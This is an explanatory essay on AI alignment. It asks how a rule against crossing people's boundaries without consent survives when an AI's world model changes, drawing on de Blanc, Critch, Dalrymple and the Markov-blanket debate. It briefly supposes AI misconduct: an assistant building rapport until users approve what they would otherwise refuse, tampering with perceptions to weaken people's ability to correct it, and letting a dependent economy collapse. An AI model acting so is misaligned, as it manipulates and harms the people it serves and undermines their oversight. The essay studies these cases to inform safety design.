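# Learned rules against crossing human boundaries when an AI's description of the world changes

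## The rule, the change of description and three ways to ground a boundary

When an AI system learns a rule from examples, what it learns depends on how it describes the world. A household robot can obey "do not touch the vase" only if something in its description picks out vases. A system that keeps learning may come to describe the world quite differently, and a rule that made sense in the old terms may have no clear meaning in the new ones. AI safety researchers call this an ontological crisis, and they use "ontology identification" for the task of finding the old things in the new description. The literature is small and begins with *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011). Most of this literature is about goals that a designer wants a machine to pursue, and much less is about things a machine must not do to people.

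A system could learn the rule "do not cross a person's boundary without consent" from ordinary cases: a nurse asks before drawing blood, a visitor knocks and waits, and everyone who sees a stranger on a train slip a hand into someone's coat agrees that it was wrong. For the purposes of the rule, the boundary is whatever separates a person from the rest of the world. A crossing is any influence that passes the boundary other than through the person's own senses and actions, so injecting someone is a crossing but talking to them is not. A violation is a crossing the person has not permitted, so a nurse who draws blood with the patient's consent crosses the boundary without violating it.

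These examples rely on skins, coats and front doors to mark the boundaries. Suppose the system later describes the same scenes in terms of molecules. The new description contains molecules, some of which hold together more tightly than others, with water and heat constantly passing among them. It has no basic item called "skin" or "person". The system can predict what a needle will do better than it could before, but it has no obvious way to tell whether the needle crosses a boundary.

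### World models and what a system learns from examples

A world model is the internal model a system uses to predict what happens, though people use the term loosely. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, applies it to any learned representation of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, and adds that different models may work at different levels of abstraction. A world model's ontology is the set of kinds of things and variables it uses to describe the world. An ontology shift is a change in those kinds or variables.

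Capable systems probably have world models, whether or not anyone designed them in. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that, in an environment it can fully observe, an agent that comes close enough to the best possible performance on a diverse enough set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of that environment. The error of the model one can recover from such an agent shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n measures how much planning its goals require. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, though the model recovered from the random ones is less accurate.

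Both theorems guarantee that the model predicts well, but not that it contains people, because models that use different concepts can all predict well. *Constituting What Counts*, a paper on human-AI "ontological translation", takes a similar view of current systems, arguing that humans and machines each build their own picture of what exists and that these pictures do not automatically match.

The molecular case is extreme. A practical system would probably keep several levels of description at once, reasoning about wings when it designs an aircraft and about atoms when it does chemistry, as Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article from an online reference work on AI alignment, expects. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the theory of agents that are part of their own environment, finds the human case somewhat reassuring. Human values do not refer to the lowest level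 of physics, so people can keep them when their theory of physics changes. A system that keeps "person" as a high-level item may be able to do the same. The worry then is how well that item still fits the levels below it, and which level the system uses when they conflict.

A system that learns the boundary rule from cases labelled "violation" or "fine" learns it as a convention. The labels come without reasons, so the system learns where people draw the line but not why. Spizzirri (2025) makes the general point in *The Specification Trap* that a choice looks the same in preference data whether the person acted on a deep commitment, a whim or a misunderstanding. This ambiguity is easy to miss with boundaries, because in ordinary life the possible reasons all support the same label. An unwanted needle breaks the surface of the body, alters its chemistry, hurts, and takes away the person's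 chance to refuse, so a rule against any one of these would fit the label.

A boundary's grounding is what makes it correct to draw the boundary in one place rather than another. This is separate from how the boundary is learned, so a boundary learned as a convention is not necessarily a convention. For example, a pupil can learn by rote that whales are mammals, but whales would be mammals even if nobody had ever taught it.

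### A new description, or a new thing in the world

"Ontology shift" covers two different events that discussions often confuse. In the first, the system describes the same world differently, for example by modeling cells where it used to model bodies. In the second, the world itself acquires something the examples never contained, such as a brain implant or an upload (a person's mind running on a computer).

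In a University of Tartu philosophy thesis, *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) makes nearly the same division. Some shifts change a model's granularity, making it more or less detailed about the same object. Others change the context. For example, an economic adviser built for whole countries gives bad advice when used for a single household.

Even among changes of granularity, some are much harder than others. In the easy ones, the old concept can be carried across by a bridge law, a statement that ties a term in one theory to a term in another. Physicists did this when they explained heat by the motion of molecules. Pain is harder because different physical states in different bodies can all be pain, and no single bridge law picks them out. The boundary rule probably contains terms of both sorts. We can imagine a workable bridge law for "skin", but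 "consent" looks much more like "pain".

Stuart Armstrong, who works on these problems under the name concept extrapolation, does not draw a sharp line between the two events. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), a podcast interview, he put all such changes on one continuum, from a car in a new colour to a wholesale change of ontology. He is probably right about difficulty, but the two events leave a designer with different evidence. When only the description changes, the designer still has the old cases and their verdicts. The nurse, the needle and the arm are the same as before, so if the translated rule permits a needle that the old rule forbade, the translation is wrong. With a new case such as an upload, the designer has no old verdict to check against.

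A change of description also doesn't require a scientific discovery. According to Arbital, a system will probably find a more efficient internal way to represent the same objects long before it finds new physics. A new description can also lead to new things in the world, since a system that models cells can make plans at the level of cells, and some of those plans may create things that didn't exist before.

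### Nothing, several things, or too much

After either kind of shift, a rule can fail in three ways. Its key term may refer to nothing, have several possible meanings, or apply to things nobody meant it to cover.

A machine for making diamond is the standard example of a term that refers to nothing. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) imagines programmers who label outcomes by the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and who hard-code a tool that finds these atoms in the system's model. The system then develops a nuclear model of physics, whose basic items are protons, neutrons and electrons. The tool finds no carbon in this model, so all outcomes score the same under it, and the system's choices depend on the tiny remaining probability that fundamental carbon atoms exist. A chemist would recognize a nucleus with six protons as carbon, but Soares knew of no general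 method that would lead the system to the same conclusion.

*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) notes the same hazard for any goal that refers to a model the agent has yet to learn. The specification may match no structure in that model, in which case the agent fails or keeps searching. The hazard is worse for a prohibition than for a goal. The diamond machine that finds no carbon still acts on the remote chance that fundamental carbon exists, but it is indifferent between all outcomes in the world it now believes in. A system whose model has no "skin" loses the constraint that depends on that concept but keeps all its other goals.

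Concepts split because most of them are collections of correlated features. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of death, which it says meant, before the twentieth century, that the heart had stopped. That definition worked while a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain all occurred together. Medicine then separated them, and people had to choose which one they had meant. Franklin and colleagues hold that every human concept outside mathematics is a collection of this kind and can split in the same way.

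Armstrong said in the interview that an old concept sometimes has one clear successor and sometimes has several. "Temperature", for example, now means both a derivative of energy with respect to entropy and the feeling of a hot day. Either of the boundary rule's main terms can also end up with several successors. Spizzirri describes how this might happen to "consent". An assistant learns to get explicit approval before it acts. Later it becomes good at building rapport, and users approve things they would have refused without the relationship. Explicit approval and unmanipulated choice used to be the same for practical purposes, but now they differ.

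The training examples show little about where a concept will split. Armstrong gives the example of images that each show one digit twice, one copy above the other. A human sees two features, the top digit and the bottom digit. A classifier could use hundreds, because each curve of each digit is enough to predict the label, and only later images show which features can vary separately. Franklin and colleagues conclude that systems must keep retraining after deployment. Spizzirri agrees that a fixed specification is the danger but doubts that new preference data will remove it, because people express their new preferences in the old vocabulary.

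A rule spreads when its old test is still applied mechanically to cases it was never meant to cover. Franklin and colleagues imagine a police AI that uses the old definition of death and arrests heart transplant surgeons. The boundary rule could spread in the same way. Radio waves from a single phone pass through every body in the room without anyone sensing them. A system that describes the world finely enough to track those waves could count each one as a crossing, and so treat every phone call as a series of violations.

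Spreading can also settle moral questions that nobody has discussed. Arbital's example is the chimpanzee. If a system rewrites "person" in terms of brain regions and cognitive abilities, the new category will either include chimpanzees or exclude them, even though whoever rewrote it may have seen this as a purely technical change.

Hopster and Löhr, two philosophers of technology, give a similar list of problems that new technology creates for human concepts: gaps, overlaps and misalignments. An overlap, where more than one existing concept fits a new device, resembles splitting in reverse. A gap is a new thing that no existing concept fits, which is the opposite of the diamond case, where the machine has a concept but nothing that matches it.

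Having the system ask its programmers when it is unsure may not solve the problem. Arbital points out that "programmer" is also a term in the system's model, so the same problem can arise in identifying the programmers. The difficulty is worse for this rule because the rule itself requires asking a person, and a system that cannot find persons in its model cannot identify whom to ask.

### A corridor with one place too many

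De Blanc's paper gives the basic mechanism in a form small enough to check by hand. An agent starts with an old ontology, O₀, and a utility function, U, that assigns a number to each old state. It then comes to believe that a new ontology, O₁, is more accurate, but U assigns no numbers to the new states. De Blanc therefore builds a stochastic map, φ, from each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The new state's score is the average of the old scores under that distribution. This gives a utility function on the new ontology, written U∘φ.

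The hard part is choosing φ. De Blanc wants it to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are identical except for those names, φ should match each state to its counterpart, and if they are nearly identical, φ should come close to doing so.

Each model has a finite set of hidden states. A matrix T for each action gives the probabilities of moving from state to state, and a matrix A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state. De Blanc adds a second map, ψ, from old states to new ones (the paper writes it φ⁻¹, though it need not be a true inverse), and asks that each model be able to simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model with φ, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back with ψ should give roughly what the new model predicts directly. So for every action, ψT₀φ should be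 close to T₁, and φT₁ψ close to T₀. For the sensor predictions, A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁ψ close to A₀.

De Blanc measures closeness by Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows without limit as the stand-in gives less and less probability to something that really happens. The best pair of maps has the smallest total divergence. The printed formula has an extra map in its sensor terms, apparently by mistake, since the matrices could not be multiplied as written.

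The worked example is a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four places. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end. Its sensors show whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither, and its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. De Blanc ran a simple hill-climbing search ten times from random starting points, and the best run gave this map from new places to old:

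| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (middle) | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Composing them with the map gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, so the agent still heads for the right end, as most people would expect.

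The map preserves the right end because the sensors identify it. If φ sent new place 5 to one of the old middle places, the old model would predict the reading "neither end" where the agent sees the right end, and the divergence would be infinite. The sensors give the same reading at all the places in between, so only the pattern of movement can distinguish them. New places 2 and 4 are each one step from an end, as old places 2 and 3 were, so they map cleanly onto those places. New place 3 is two steps from both ends, and the old corridor had no such place. Since the corridor looks the same from either end, nothing favours old place 2 over old place 3, and the map gives each about a half.

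De Blanc remarks that a round trip through both maps nearly recovers the starting point. This is roughly true for trips that start in the old corridor, where an agent that starts in any middle place returns there with a probability of about 0.85. It is less accurate for the new corridor, where an agent that starts in place 3 has a 0.276 chance of returning there and is more likely to land in place 2 (0.360) or place 4 (0.355).

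The same map can be applied to a boundary, though de Blanc did not run this case. Suppose a person occupies the right half of the old corridor, and the rule forbids the agent from entering old places 3 and 4. A violation scores 1 and everything else scores 0. After translation, the five new places score 0, 0, 0.496, 1 and 1. The agent must still keep out of new places 4 and 5, but stepping into the middle place now counts as about half a violation. An agent that weighs violations against other goals would step there for about half the reward it would have needed to enter a forbidden place before the translation.

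The search for φ does not use U, so people's concern for a boundary does nothing to preserve it. A boundary survives translation if the system's sensors or the way things move already mark it, but it blurs if only the rule marked it.

This is one toy case, and de Blanc calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies. The method also keeps the agent's sensors and actions fixed, and it deals only with a change of description, since the corridor always had five places. It would have more trouble with things that are actually new, such as an upload. The probabilities for each new state must add up to one, so φ has to map even an upload to some mixture of old states and cannot answer "none of these".

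### Three groundings

Whether a person's skin is more like the end of the corridor or the middle depends on what fixes the boundary, and there are three main candidates.

On the objective grounding, the causal or physical structure of the world fixes the boundary, whatever anyone thinks about it. The researcher Andrew Critch, quoted by Lakin (2023), in *Boundaries / Membranes [technical]*, defines a boundary as the approximate causal separation of regions and gives cell membranes, skin and garden fences as examples. A system whose description of the world has changed should then look for the same separation in its new terms.

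On the conventional grounding, a shared human practice fixes the boundary, and that practice could have been different. The skin matters because people treat it as important in their manners, medicine and law. After an ontology shift, the system would have to find out whether a shared practice exists yet and, if so, what it now is.

Under the learnability grounding, the boundary is the one that capable learners of the same environment would converge on. A formal version uses natural latents. These are hidden variables that explain all the dependence between parts of the data, and a learner can determine them from each part alone. If the boundary is a natural latent, a better world model should contain it too, though perhaps under another name.

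## The view that a person's boundary is a fact about the world

Some boundaries seem to exist whether or not anyone has drawn them. In *Fiat and Bona Fide Boundaries*, Smith and Varzi (1997) call these bona fide boundaries and contrast them with fiat boundaries, which exist because people drew them. A bona fide boundary lies at a gap or a change in material, texture or electric charge, such as the surface of the moon or a man's skin. The border of Wyoming is a fiat boundary. So is the line in a surgical atlas between the upper and middle femur, since the bone doesn't change there.

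If a person's boundary is bona fide, people and machines can be wrong about it. A system that came to place John's surface an inch beneath his skin would be mistaken, even if everyone agreed with it. Objective grounding appeals to anyone writing a rule for a machine whose concepts will change, because the discontinuity stays where it is and the new description can be right or wrong about it.

Smith and Varzi concede that physics poses a problem for this view. At a fine enough scale ordinary objects are not continuous, so the surfaces of solid bodies are fiat boundaries, like a smooth curve drawn through scattered data points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Boundary* (2004) raises the same worry about trees, stars and the coastline of Britain, and the question of whether any bona fide boundaries are left. The boundary rule has to keep working when the AI's description shifts in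 this way from skins to molecules, but a boundary defined as a surface is lost in that shift.

A defender of this view therefore needs to base the boundary on something other than a surface. *Sixteen Days* (Smith and Brogaard, 2003), a paper on when a human being begins to exist, suggests an alternative. *Nine Months* restates that paper's account of an organism as a causal system "relatively isolated from its surroundings", with a covering that shields it and mechanisms that restore its internal cycles. A swarm of molecules can have all these properties to some degree, even if it has no smooth edge.

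### Critch's definition

Andrew Critch has expressed the idea of causal isolation mathematically. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) uses "boundary" to mean a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, rather than "an arbitrary constraint or social norm". The layer's existence does not depend entirely on that system's own judgement. His examples include membranes, skin, fences, firewalls and national borders.

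Smith and Varzi would call the national border a fiat boundary. The two lists are compatible if Critch's test is whether a border reduces one side's influence on the other. People drew both the guarded frontier and the line that exists only on a map, but only the guarded frontier reduces influence. So a convention can produce a boundary in Critch's sense, but the boundary then consists of what the guards and fences do.

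*«Boundaries», Part 3a* (Critch, 2022) gives the formal version. It defines W as the complete state of the world at one moment and assumes that the next state depends only on the present one. Critch then divides W into four parts that do not overlap and together cover all of it. The parts need not be separate regions of space, and the examples in the table are only rough illustrations.

| Part | In a person, roughly | What may directly affect its next state |
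|---|---|---|
| Viscera (V) | Organs and thoughts | V, A, P |
| Active boundary (A) | Speech and movement | V, A, P |
| Passive boundary (P) | What the eyes, ears and skin register | A, P, E |
| Environment (E) | Everything else | A, P, E |

No causal arrows run from E to V or A, or from V to E or P. The outside (E) can therefore change the inside (V) only through what the person perceives (P), and the inside can change the outside only through what the person does (A).

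Real people leak, so Critch requires this pattern to hold only approximately and measures the leaks with two numbers. A prime marks the next time step:

Infiltration = Aggₜ I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Aggₜ I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Here I(X ; Y | Z) is conditional mutual information. It measures, in bits, how much learning Y improves a prediction of X for someone who already knows Z. Aggₜ combines the results over time, for example as an average or a maximum.

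Suppose an observer knows everything about a person's current insides, actions and perceptions. Infiltration is how much knowing the rest of the world would improve the observer's prediction of the person's insides and actions a moment later. If it is zero, anything outside that is about to affect the person has already shown up in their perceptions. Exfiltration is how much knowing the person's insides would improve a prediction of what happens around them, if the observer already knows the surroundings and the boundary. A brain scanner that reads someone's thoughts raises exfiltration, which is why *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* describes low exfiltration as privacy.

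Infiltration can be zero even when someone is certain to cross a person's boundary. In an example that is not Critch's, a stranger may inject a sleeping person with a drug that has an unmistakable effect, and nothing the person perceives gives any warning. If the chance of an injection is one half, infiltration is one bit. If the chance is one in a thousand, it is about 0.011 bits. If the injection is certain, infiltration is zero, because an observer who knows the odds can predict the drug's effect without looking at the stranger.

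So infiltration doesn't measure harm, and a machine that computed it from its own settled plans could give a planned injection a score of zero. The causal diagram handles this case better, because it has an arrow from the stranger to the sleeper's blood however predictable the stranger is. A designer could fix the infiltration measure by computing it over a range of actions the machine might take, instead of only the one it expects to take, but someone would have to choose that range.

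### Consent as part of the person's own decision rule

A boundary in this sense belongs to a living system. Critch requires the system's viscera and boundary together to carry out a decision process that preserves the whole arrangement, including the process itself. He writes this process as a decision rule, r, which takes the present V, A and P as inputs, but not the environment, and returns probabilities for the next V and A.

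The rule is a description of the person, and it can be inaccurate. Critch compares its predictions with what actually happens to V and A, and calls the mismatch description error. One possible measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence that de Blanc used for the corridor. If the error is zero, infiltration is also zero. If the error stays small over some period, the boundary has stayed mostly intact and the system's own choices have not destroyed it. Description error doesn't depend on how wise those choices are, so a reckless person who survives has a boundary as much as a prudent one does.

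On this view, crossing a boundary with consent does not violate it. Critch imagines two single-celled paramecia, Alex and Bailey. Alex opens its membrane to exchange DNA. If Bailey's decision rule keeps operating and itself produces the decision to open up, DNA crosses Bailey's boundary without violating it. The same account fits a nurse who draws blood from a willing patient. The patient's consent is a fact about what caused the patient to hold out an arm, and a system could in principle discover that fact without knowing any human customs.

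It is less clear that this covers what people mean by consent. The assistant from the previous section builds rapport until its users approve things they would otherwise have refused. It affects them only through their eyes and ears, so infiltration may be zero, and their decision rules keep operating throughout. Critch wants to exclude at least some cases like this. A later post in the same series, quoted in *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), says that an AI must not tamper with people's perceptions in ways that reduce their autonomy to decide whether to correct it. But the formula doesn't distinguish this kind of tampering from conversation.

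Surgery is a hard case because the patient consents beforehand but is unconscious during the operation, and so cannot give permission then. The AI safety researcher David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, uses this example in the dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024). An overzealous protector of boundaries would stop the operation, and the patient could do nothing about it. Dalrymple thinks the remedy is a "boundary protocol" for granting permission, but he did not see how to work out the mathematics.

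### Why a change of description should not matter

Critch's definition uses only states, causes and information, which any world model that predicts well should be able to express. It doesn't mention skin, blood or molecules. Soares's diamond machine failed because its goal depended on finding carbon in the new model. A system with Critch's definition would instead look for whatever part of the new model is sealed off in the way the definition requires. In de Blanc's corridor, the workings of the world distinguish the right-hand end but not the middle, and Critch is betting that a person is like the right-hand end.

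Another reason for optimism is that conditional mutual information doesn't depend on the names or units of the variables. If a new description maps each of V, A, P and E one-to-one onto its own counterpart, infiltration stays exactly the same. But a description in molecules is usually finer than the old one, so the mapping is not one-to-one and infiltration can change.

Critch also makes a social argument, which he labels speculation. Independent parties who need to coordinate tend to settle on rules they can all state. Boundaries can be described in terms of causation and information, which very different minds could share, so respect for boundaries may be easier to agree on than most other preferences. For the same reason, Critch treats boundaries as more fundamental than preferences.

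Dalrymple built a safety plan on this hope. In December 2022, in a passage that the compilation reproduces, he described boundaries as a core safety property against which to check a machine's behaviour. This property would at least imply that people don't die, and it would hold relative to "alien and shifting predictive ontologies". The same month he proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, the possible futures in a world model have some set of features that people can understand, and keeping all of these features near zero is feasible and makes it very likely that humanity survives. If he is right, a designer could make a very capable machine safe with a fairly short list of prohibitions, without teaching it everything people value.

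Such a list would cover violence and pandemics, which cross people's boundaries from outside. Dalrymple acknowledged that it would probably not cover cancer, because a tumour grows inside the boundary and a machine would have to cross it to help. By August 2023 he was proposing to confine superintelligent systems and extract from them only plans for bounded tasks that verifiably respect humans' natural boundaries. The proposal was meant to work even if the systems never valued humans for their own sake.

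A comment under the compilation gives a good counterexample to the claim that respecting boundaries is enough to keep people safe. An AI automates the whole economy, waits until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stops maintaining the machines. Huge numbers of people die, even though the AI has not crossed anyone's boundary. The compiler replies that if the AI had promised to support people, it would be stealing from them. That may be right, but the rule would then need a theory of promises, which are much harder to find in a causal diagram than membranes are.

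Dalrymple takes a more modest position in the 2024 dialogue than the hypothesis suggests. He agrees that protecting boundaries will not be enough for safety, and that clean air and water, for example, would need their own specifications. He also expects people to help build the system's ontology. The system might then identify things with boundaries by interpreting a neutral causal model, or its designers might build the concept of a boundary into the terms in which it forms any ontology, so that those ontologies tend to include people as objects. These precautions are sensible, and they suggest that he doesn't expect boundaries to be identifiable in an arbitrary alien ontology without such help.

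### Whether the blanket is in the world or in the model

Critch describes a boundary as an approximate, directed Markov blanket. The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed Markov blankets for Bayesian networks, which are diagrams that use arrows to show how variables depend on each other. A variable's blanket is the set of other variables that, once known, make the rest of the network irrelevant to predicting it. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others later used Markov blankets to describe the physical boundaries of cells, organisms and minds.

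Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that this later use mistakes a feature of the model for a feature of the world. Their main example is Friston's simulation of a primordial soup, in which particles in a fluid push and pull on their neighbours until they form a clump. Friston drew a network of which particles affected which, labelled the eight most densely connected ones as internal, and computed their blanket. The blanket formed a ring around them, much like a membrane.

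Bruineberg and colleagues object that Friston's choices produced much of this result. He counted electrochemical influences between particles but, without giving a reason, ignored the Newtonian forces also in the simulation. He also had to specify which particles were inside before he could compute a blanket. Mathematically, a blanket around half a cell is as valid as one around the whole cell.

They also use the knee-jerk reflex to show that a blanket can contain the wrong things. A doctor's hammer and the patient's motor command can each make the spinal neurons fire. If we know that the neurons fired, learning that the hammer struck makes it less likely that the patient meant to kick. The hammer therefore carries information about the command, so the blanket around the command has to include it, even though hardly anyone would call the hammer part of the patient's boundary.

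Critch's version avoids this problem. Its only test is whether the environment helps to predict the person's next state, given the present one, so the hammer doesn't count as part of the boundary just because it shares an effect with the command.

Where a Markov blanket puts a person's boundary still depends on how detailed the model is. In the knee-jerk reflex, a hammer strikes a tendon, the tendon pulls on a muscle, and the muscle sends a signal to the spine. Adding steps to the model changes which cause comes last before the neurons, and there is always a closer one, down to the ions at the final gate. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that independence holds relative to a model, and that people choose models to suit their data and purposes. Using blankets to settle where an agent ends requires added metaphysical premises, and those premises then determine the answer.

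The philosopher Andy Clark, whom Bruineberg and colleagues quote, had already taken a more careful realist position. For Clark, a blanket in a good model is evidence of some real boundary that produces the independence. Bruineberg and colleagues find this relatively unobjectionable but point out that it assumes a close match between model and world. One reply, in the commentaries published with their article, is that nobody should expect a general theory of agents to yield a single boundary, and that needing extra assumptions doesn't make the results arbitrary or unreal.

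That is a fair defence of realism, but a prohibition also has to specify which boundary it protects. *How to determine the boundaries of the mind* (Kirchhoff and Kiverstein, 2019) defends a realist use of blankets and concludes that the mind's boundary is nested, exists at several scales and sometimes takes in objects outside the body. All of these boundaries may be real, and whether a machine may delete someone's notes depends on which one the rule protects.

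Critch can answer the objection differently, because he explicitly defines W as the full state of the world rather than a simplified model of it. His boundary is therefore a fact about the world by definition. But nobody can observe W, and a machine can compute infiltration only in its own world model, where the objection applies again. Even if Critch's boundary is objective, the machine acts on its estimate of that boundary, and the estimate changes when the model does.

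Sources also disagree about how common such boundaries are. In *Recurrent, nonequilibrium systems and the Markov blanket assumption*, Aguilera and Buckley (2022) argue that living things interact with their surroundings in loops that couple almost everything to almost everything, which makes true Markov blankets highly unusual. *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on* (2022) adds that organisms continually destroy and rebuild their own boundaries. By contrast, a commenter on the compilation cites a result by Dalton Sakthivadivel that sparse connections between parts are everywhere in complex systems, and equates these connections with boundaries.

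Critch can accept that exact blankets are rare because he asks only for approximate ones, but the rule then needs a threshold. A commenter on the 2024 dialogue asks how much of which toxin one person may feed another before it counts as a violation, and whether the carbon dioxide in someone's breath is acceptable. The quantity of carbon dioxide can be measured, but it is hard to see how physics could determine the limit. If people must choose the limit, the rule again depends partly on fiat.

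### The grasshopper

Demski (2023), in *Agent Boundaries Aren’t Markov Blankets*, raised a more technical objection, which he credits to Sam Eisenstat. If a world model is a network in which each variable describes one small region of space at one time, a blanket is a fixed set of regions. *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski* illustrates the problem with a grasshopper that may hop left or right, depending on what it senses. A blanket that covers both landing places contains empty air, and one that covers neither misses the grasshopper after it hops, so no fixed set of regions contains exactly the grasshopper.

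Knowing which way the grasshopper hopped doesn't help, because a Markov blanket is a property of the whole probability model, not of one outcome. The modeller could use a variable that means "the grasshopper, wherever it is", but defining that variable requires having already found the grasshopper, so the blanket is no longer needed to find it.

Demski withdrew this version after a reply from John Wentworth, another researcher on the theory of agents. Wentworth pointed out that the argument covers only what he calls structural blankets, which are cuts through a given network. A blanket can be any variable that makes the inside independent of the outside, including one computed from the whole state of the world, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's surface, wherever that surface is at the time. Demski agreed that he had wrongly assumed a blanket must fit neatly onto a causal model.

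Wentworth granted that the simplest set-up still lacks an account of where the agent is. Demski still worried that a blanket computed in this freer way might lose its causal properties, which Critch needs to tell perception from action. Critch's own boundary is a function of the full world state, so it can move with a person. This resolves the grasshopper example, provided that someone supplies the function.

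### What the definition takes as given

Critch assumes that function, along with the others that split W into its four parts. The formulas measure how well a proposed split works but don't supply one, and low infiltration alone is a poor guide to finding a good split. Infiltration is zero if the whole universe goes into E, because there is no inside to influence, or into V, because there is no outside. A corpse in a sealed coffin probably has lower infiltration than a living person, who has to eat and breathe.

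The requirement that the system keep itself going rules out the corpse and the empty split, but it doesn't single out people. A gut bacterium meets it by maintaining itself behind a membrane, and families and nations meet it too, as Critch intends. In the 2024 dialogue, Dalrymple agrees that he wants to protect the boundaries around moral patients (beings whose interests count morally), chiefly humans. So even on the objective view, causal structure determines at most where a given being ends, not which beings the rule protects.

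The definition also assumes a single global clock. The length of a time step can matter a great deal, though Critch suggests it is not crucial. Suppose a needle injects a drug through the skin into the blood, and the skin counts as part of P. If each step lasts a microsecond, the needle spends many steps in P before the drug reaches the blood, so P already contains most of what an observer needs to predict the drug's effect, and infiltration is low. If each step lasts a minute, the drug goes from the environment to the viscera in a single step, and infiltration can be high. Dalrymple calls the single global clock "clearly inadequate" for a different reason, and would prefer to order events by which could have caused which.

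The split must also hold over a person's whole life. Scott Garrabrant, who works on related mathematics and admired Critch's post, thinks it is a mistake to model a boundary as one thing that persists along a timeline. He also doubts that every part of a boundary is clearly active or passive. Another commenter asks how the definition handles a baby who gains a boundary over years, or a dying person who gradually loses one.

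The environment has to be specified too, and *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* says it isn't clear how to do this in advance, except that the environment should end up as roughly everything that is not the human. That is good enough for today's descriptions, since a designer can point at bodies and label them. After an ontology shift, the system needs a new function from its new variables to the old four parts. Critch's measures can reject a bad candidate, such as one that puts half of someone's bloodstream in the environment, but they can't choose between candidates that seal equally well, which might include boundaries drawn around a person's skin, nervous system or household.

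## The view that a person's boundary is a convention

Critch's measures can allow several boundaries around the same person, and they set no limit on how much of a toxin one person may feed another. On the conventional view, people have settled many such questions among themselves and could have settled them differently. A commenter under *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* makes this point about property and the sovereignty of towns, which vary with culture, custom and local law. The commenter sees a practical advantage, because designers could build systems to respect the boundaries that the law already protects without deriving them from anything more fundamental.

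### Lewis's conditions

Most philosophers still start from David Lewis's 1969 definition of convention, which *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes as arguably the received view. For Lewis, a convention solves a coordination problem, a situation in which people benefit from coordinating their actions and can do so in more than one way. People in some groups greet each other with a handshake, in others with a bow or a kiss, and any of these works if everyone in the group does the same.

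The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets out Lewis's five conditions. All five must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows they hold, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. The table shows how the conditions apply to three kinds of boundary rule.

| Lewis's condition | How close to stand | Whom to touch, and how | Whose things to leave alone |
|---|---|---|---|
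| Everyone follows the rule | Nearly everyone does | Most people do | Most people do |
| Everyone expects the others to follow it | Yes | Mostly | Mostly, though people lock their doors |
| Everyone ranks the possible outcomes in about the same way | Yes, both want a comfortable conversation | Not always, since an attacker ranks them differently | No, each would rather have the disputed thing |
| If all but one follow it, everyone wants the last person to follow it too | Yes | Nearly everyone does | No, for the reason given below |
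| Everyone would feel the same about some rival rule, if the others followed that | Yes, another distance would do | Yes for greetings, no for stabbing | Rival rules exist but have the same trouble with the fourth condition |

Standing distance fits this view best. The requirement of common knowledge is the weak point, because people can share a norm without being able to put it into words. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) use conversational distance as their example of this in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. The philosopher Tyler Burge also noted that an isolated people might believe their language is the only possible one, even though it is conventional.

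Property fails the fourth condition, as the economist Robert Sugden showed with a simple game. Two people want an item worth 2, and each can either fight for it or offer to share. If both offer to share, each gets 1. If only one fights, the fighter gets 2 and the other gets nothing. If both fight, suppose each gets −1. (The encyclopedia's table gives two fighters a half each, but then fighting would always be the better choice and nobody would yield.) One stable custom is that whoever already has the item fights for it and the other person yields by offering to share. The person without the item gets 0 by yielding and −1 by fighting, but would prefer the owner to break the custom and share, which would bring them 1.

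Boundary rules often restrict one person for another's benefit. Humans keep switching between these roles, because everyone has a body and belongings to protect, so most people are glad to have the rules overall.

Leibo and colleagues use a looser definition, from the philosopher Ruth Millikan, that covers all three kinds of rule. A convention is a pattern of behaviour that people reproduce because of the weight of precedent. A norm is behaviour encouraged by a widespread convention of approval and disapproval. Conventional grounding requires only a shared practice that could have been different.

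### Where the line lies and why crossing it is wrong

Someone can believe that convention determines where a boundary lies without believing that convention makes crossing it wrong. Gilbert Harman held the stronger view that moral truths result from social convention and so hold only relative to a society's standards. The more limited view, that convention determines only where the boundary lies, is easier to accept. Deeds and local law determine which field belongs to a farmer, but the farmer's complaint against someone who poisons the cattle there doesn't seem to be based on deeds or law.

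The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart draws a similar contrast in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). It doesn't matter which side of the road the law prescribes, as long as it prescribes one. Killing is different, because very few circumstances change how much importance people place on protecting life.

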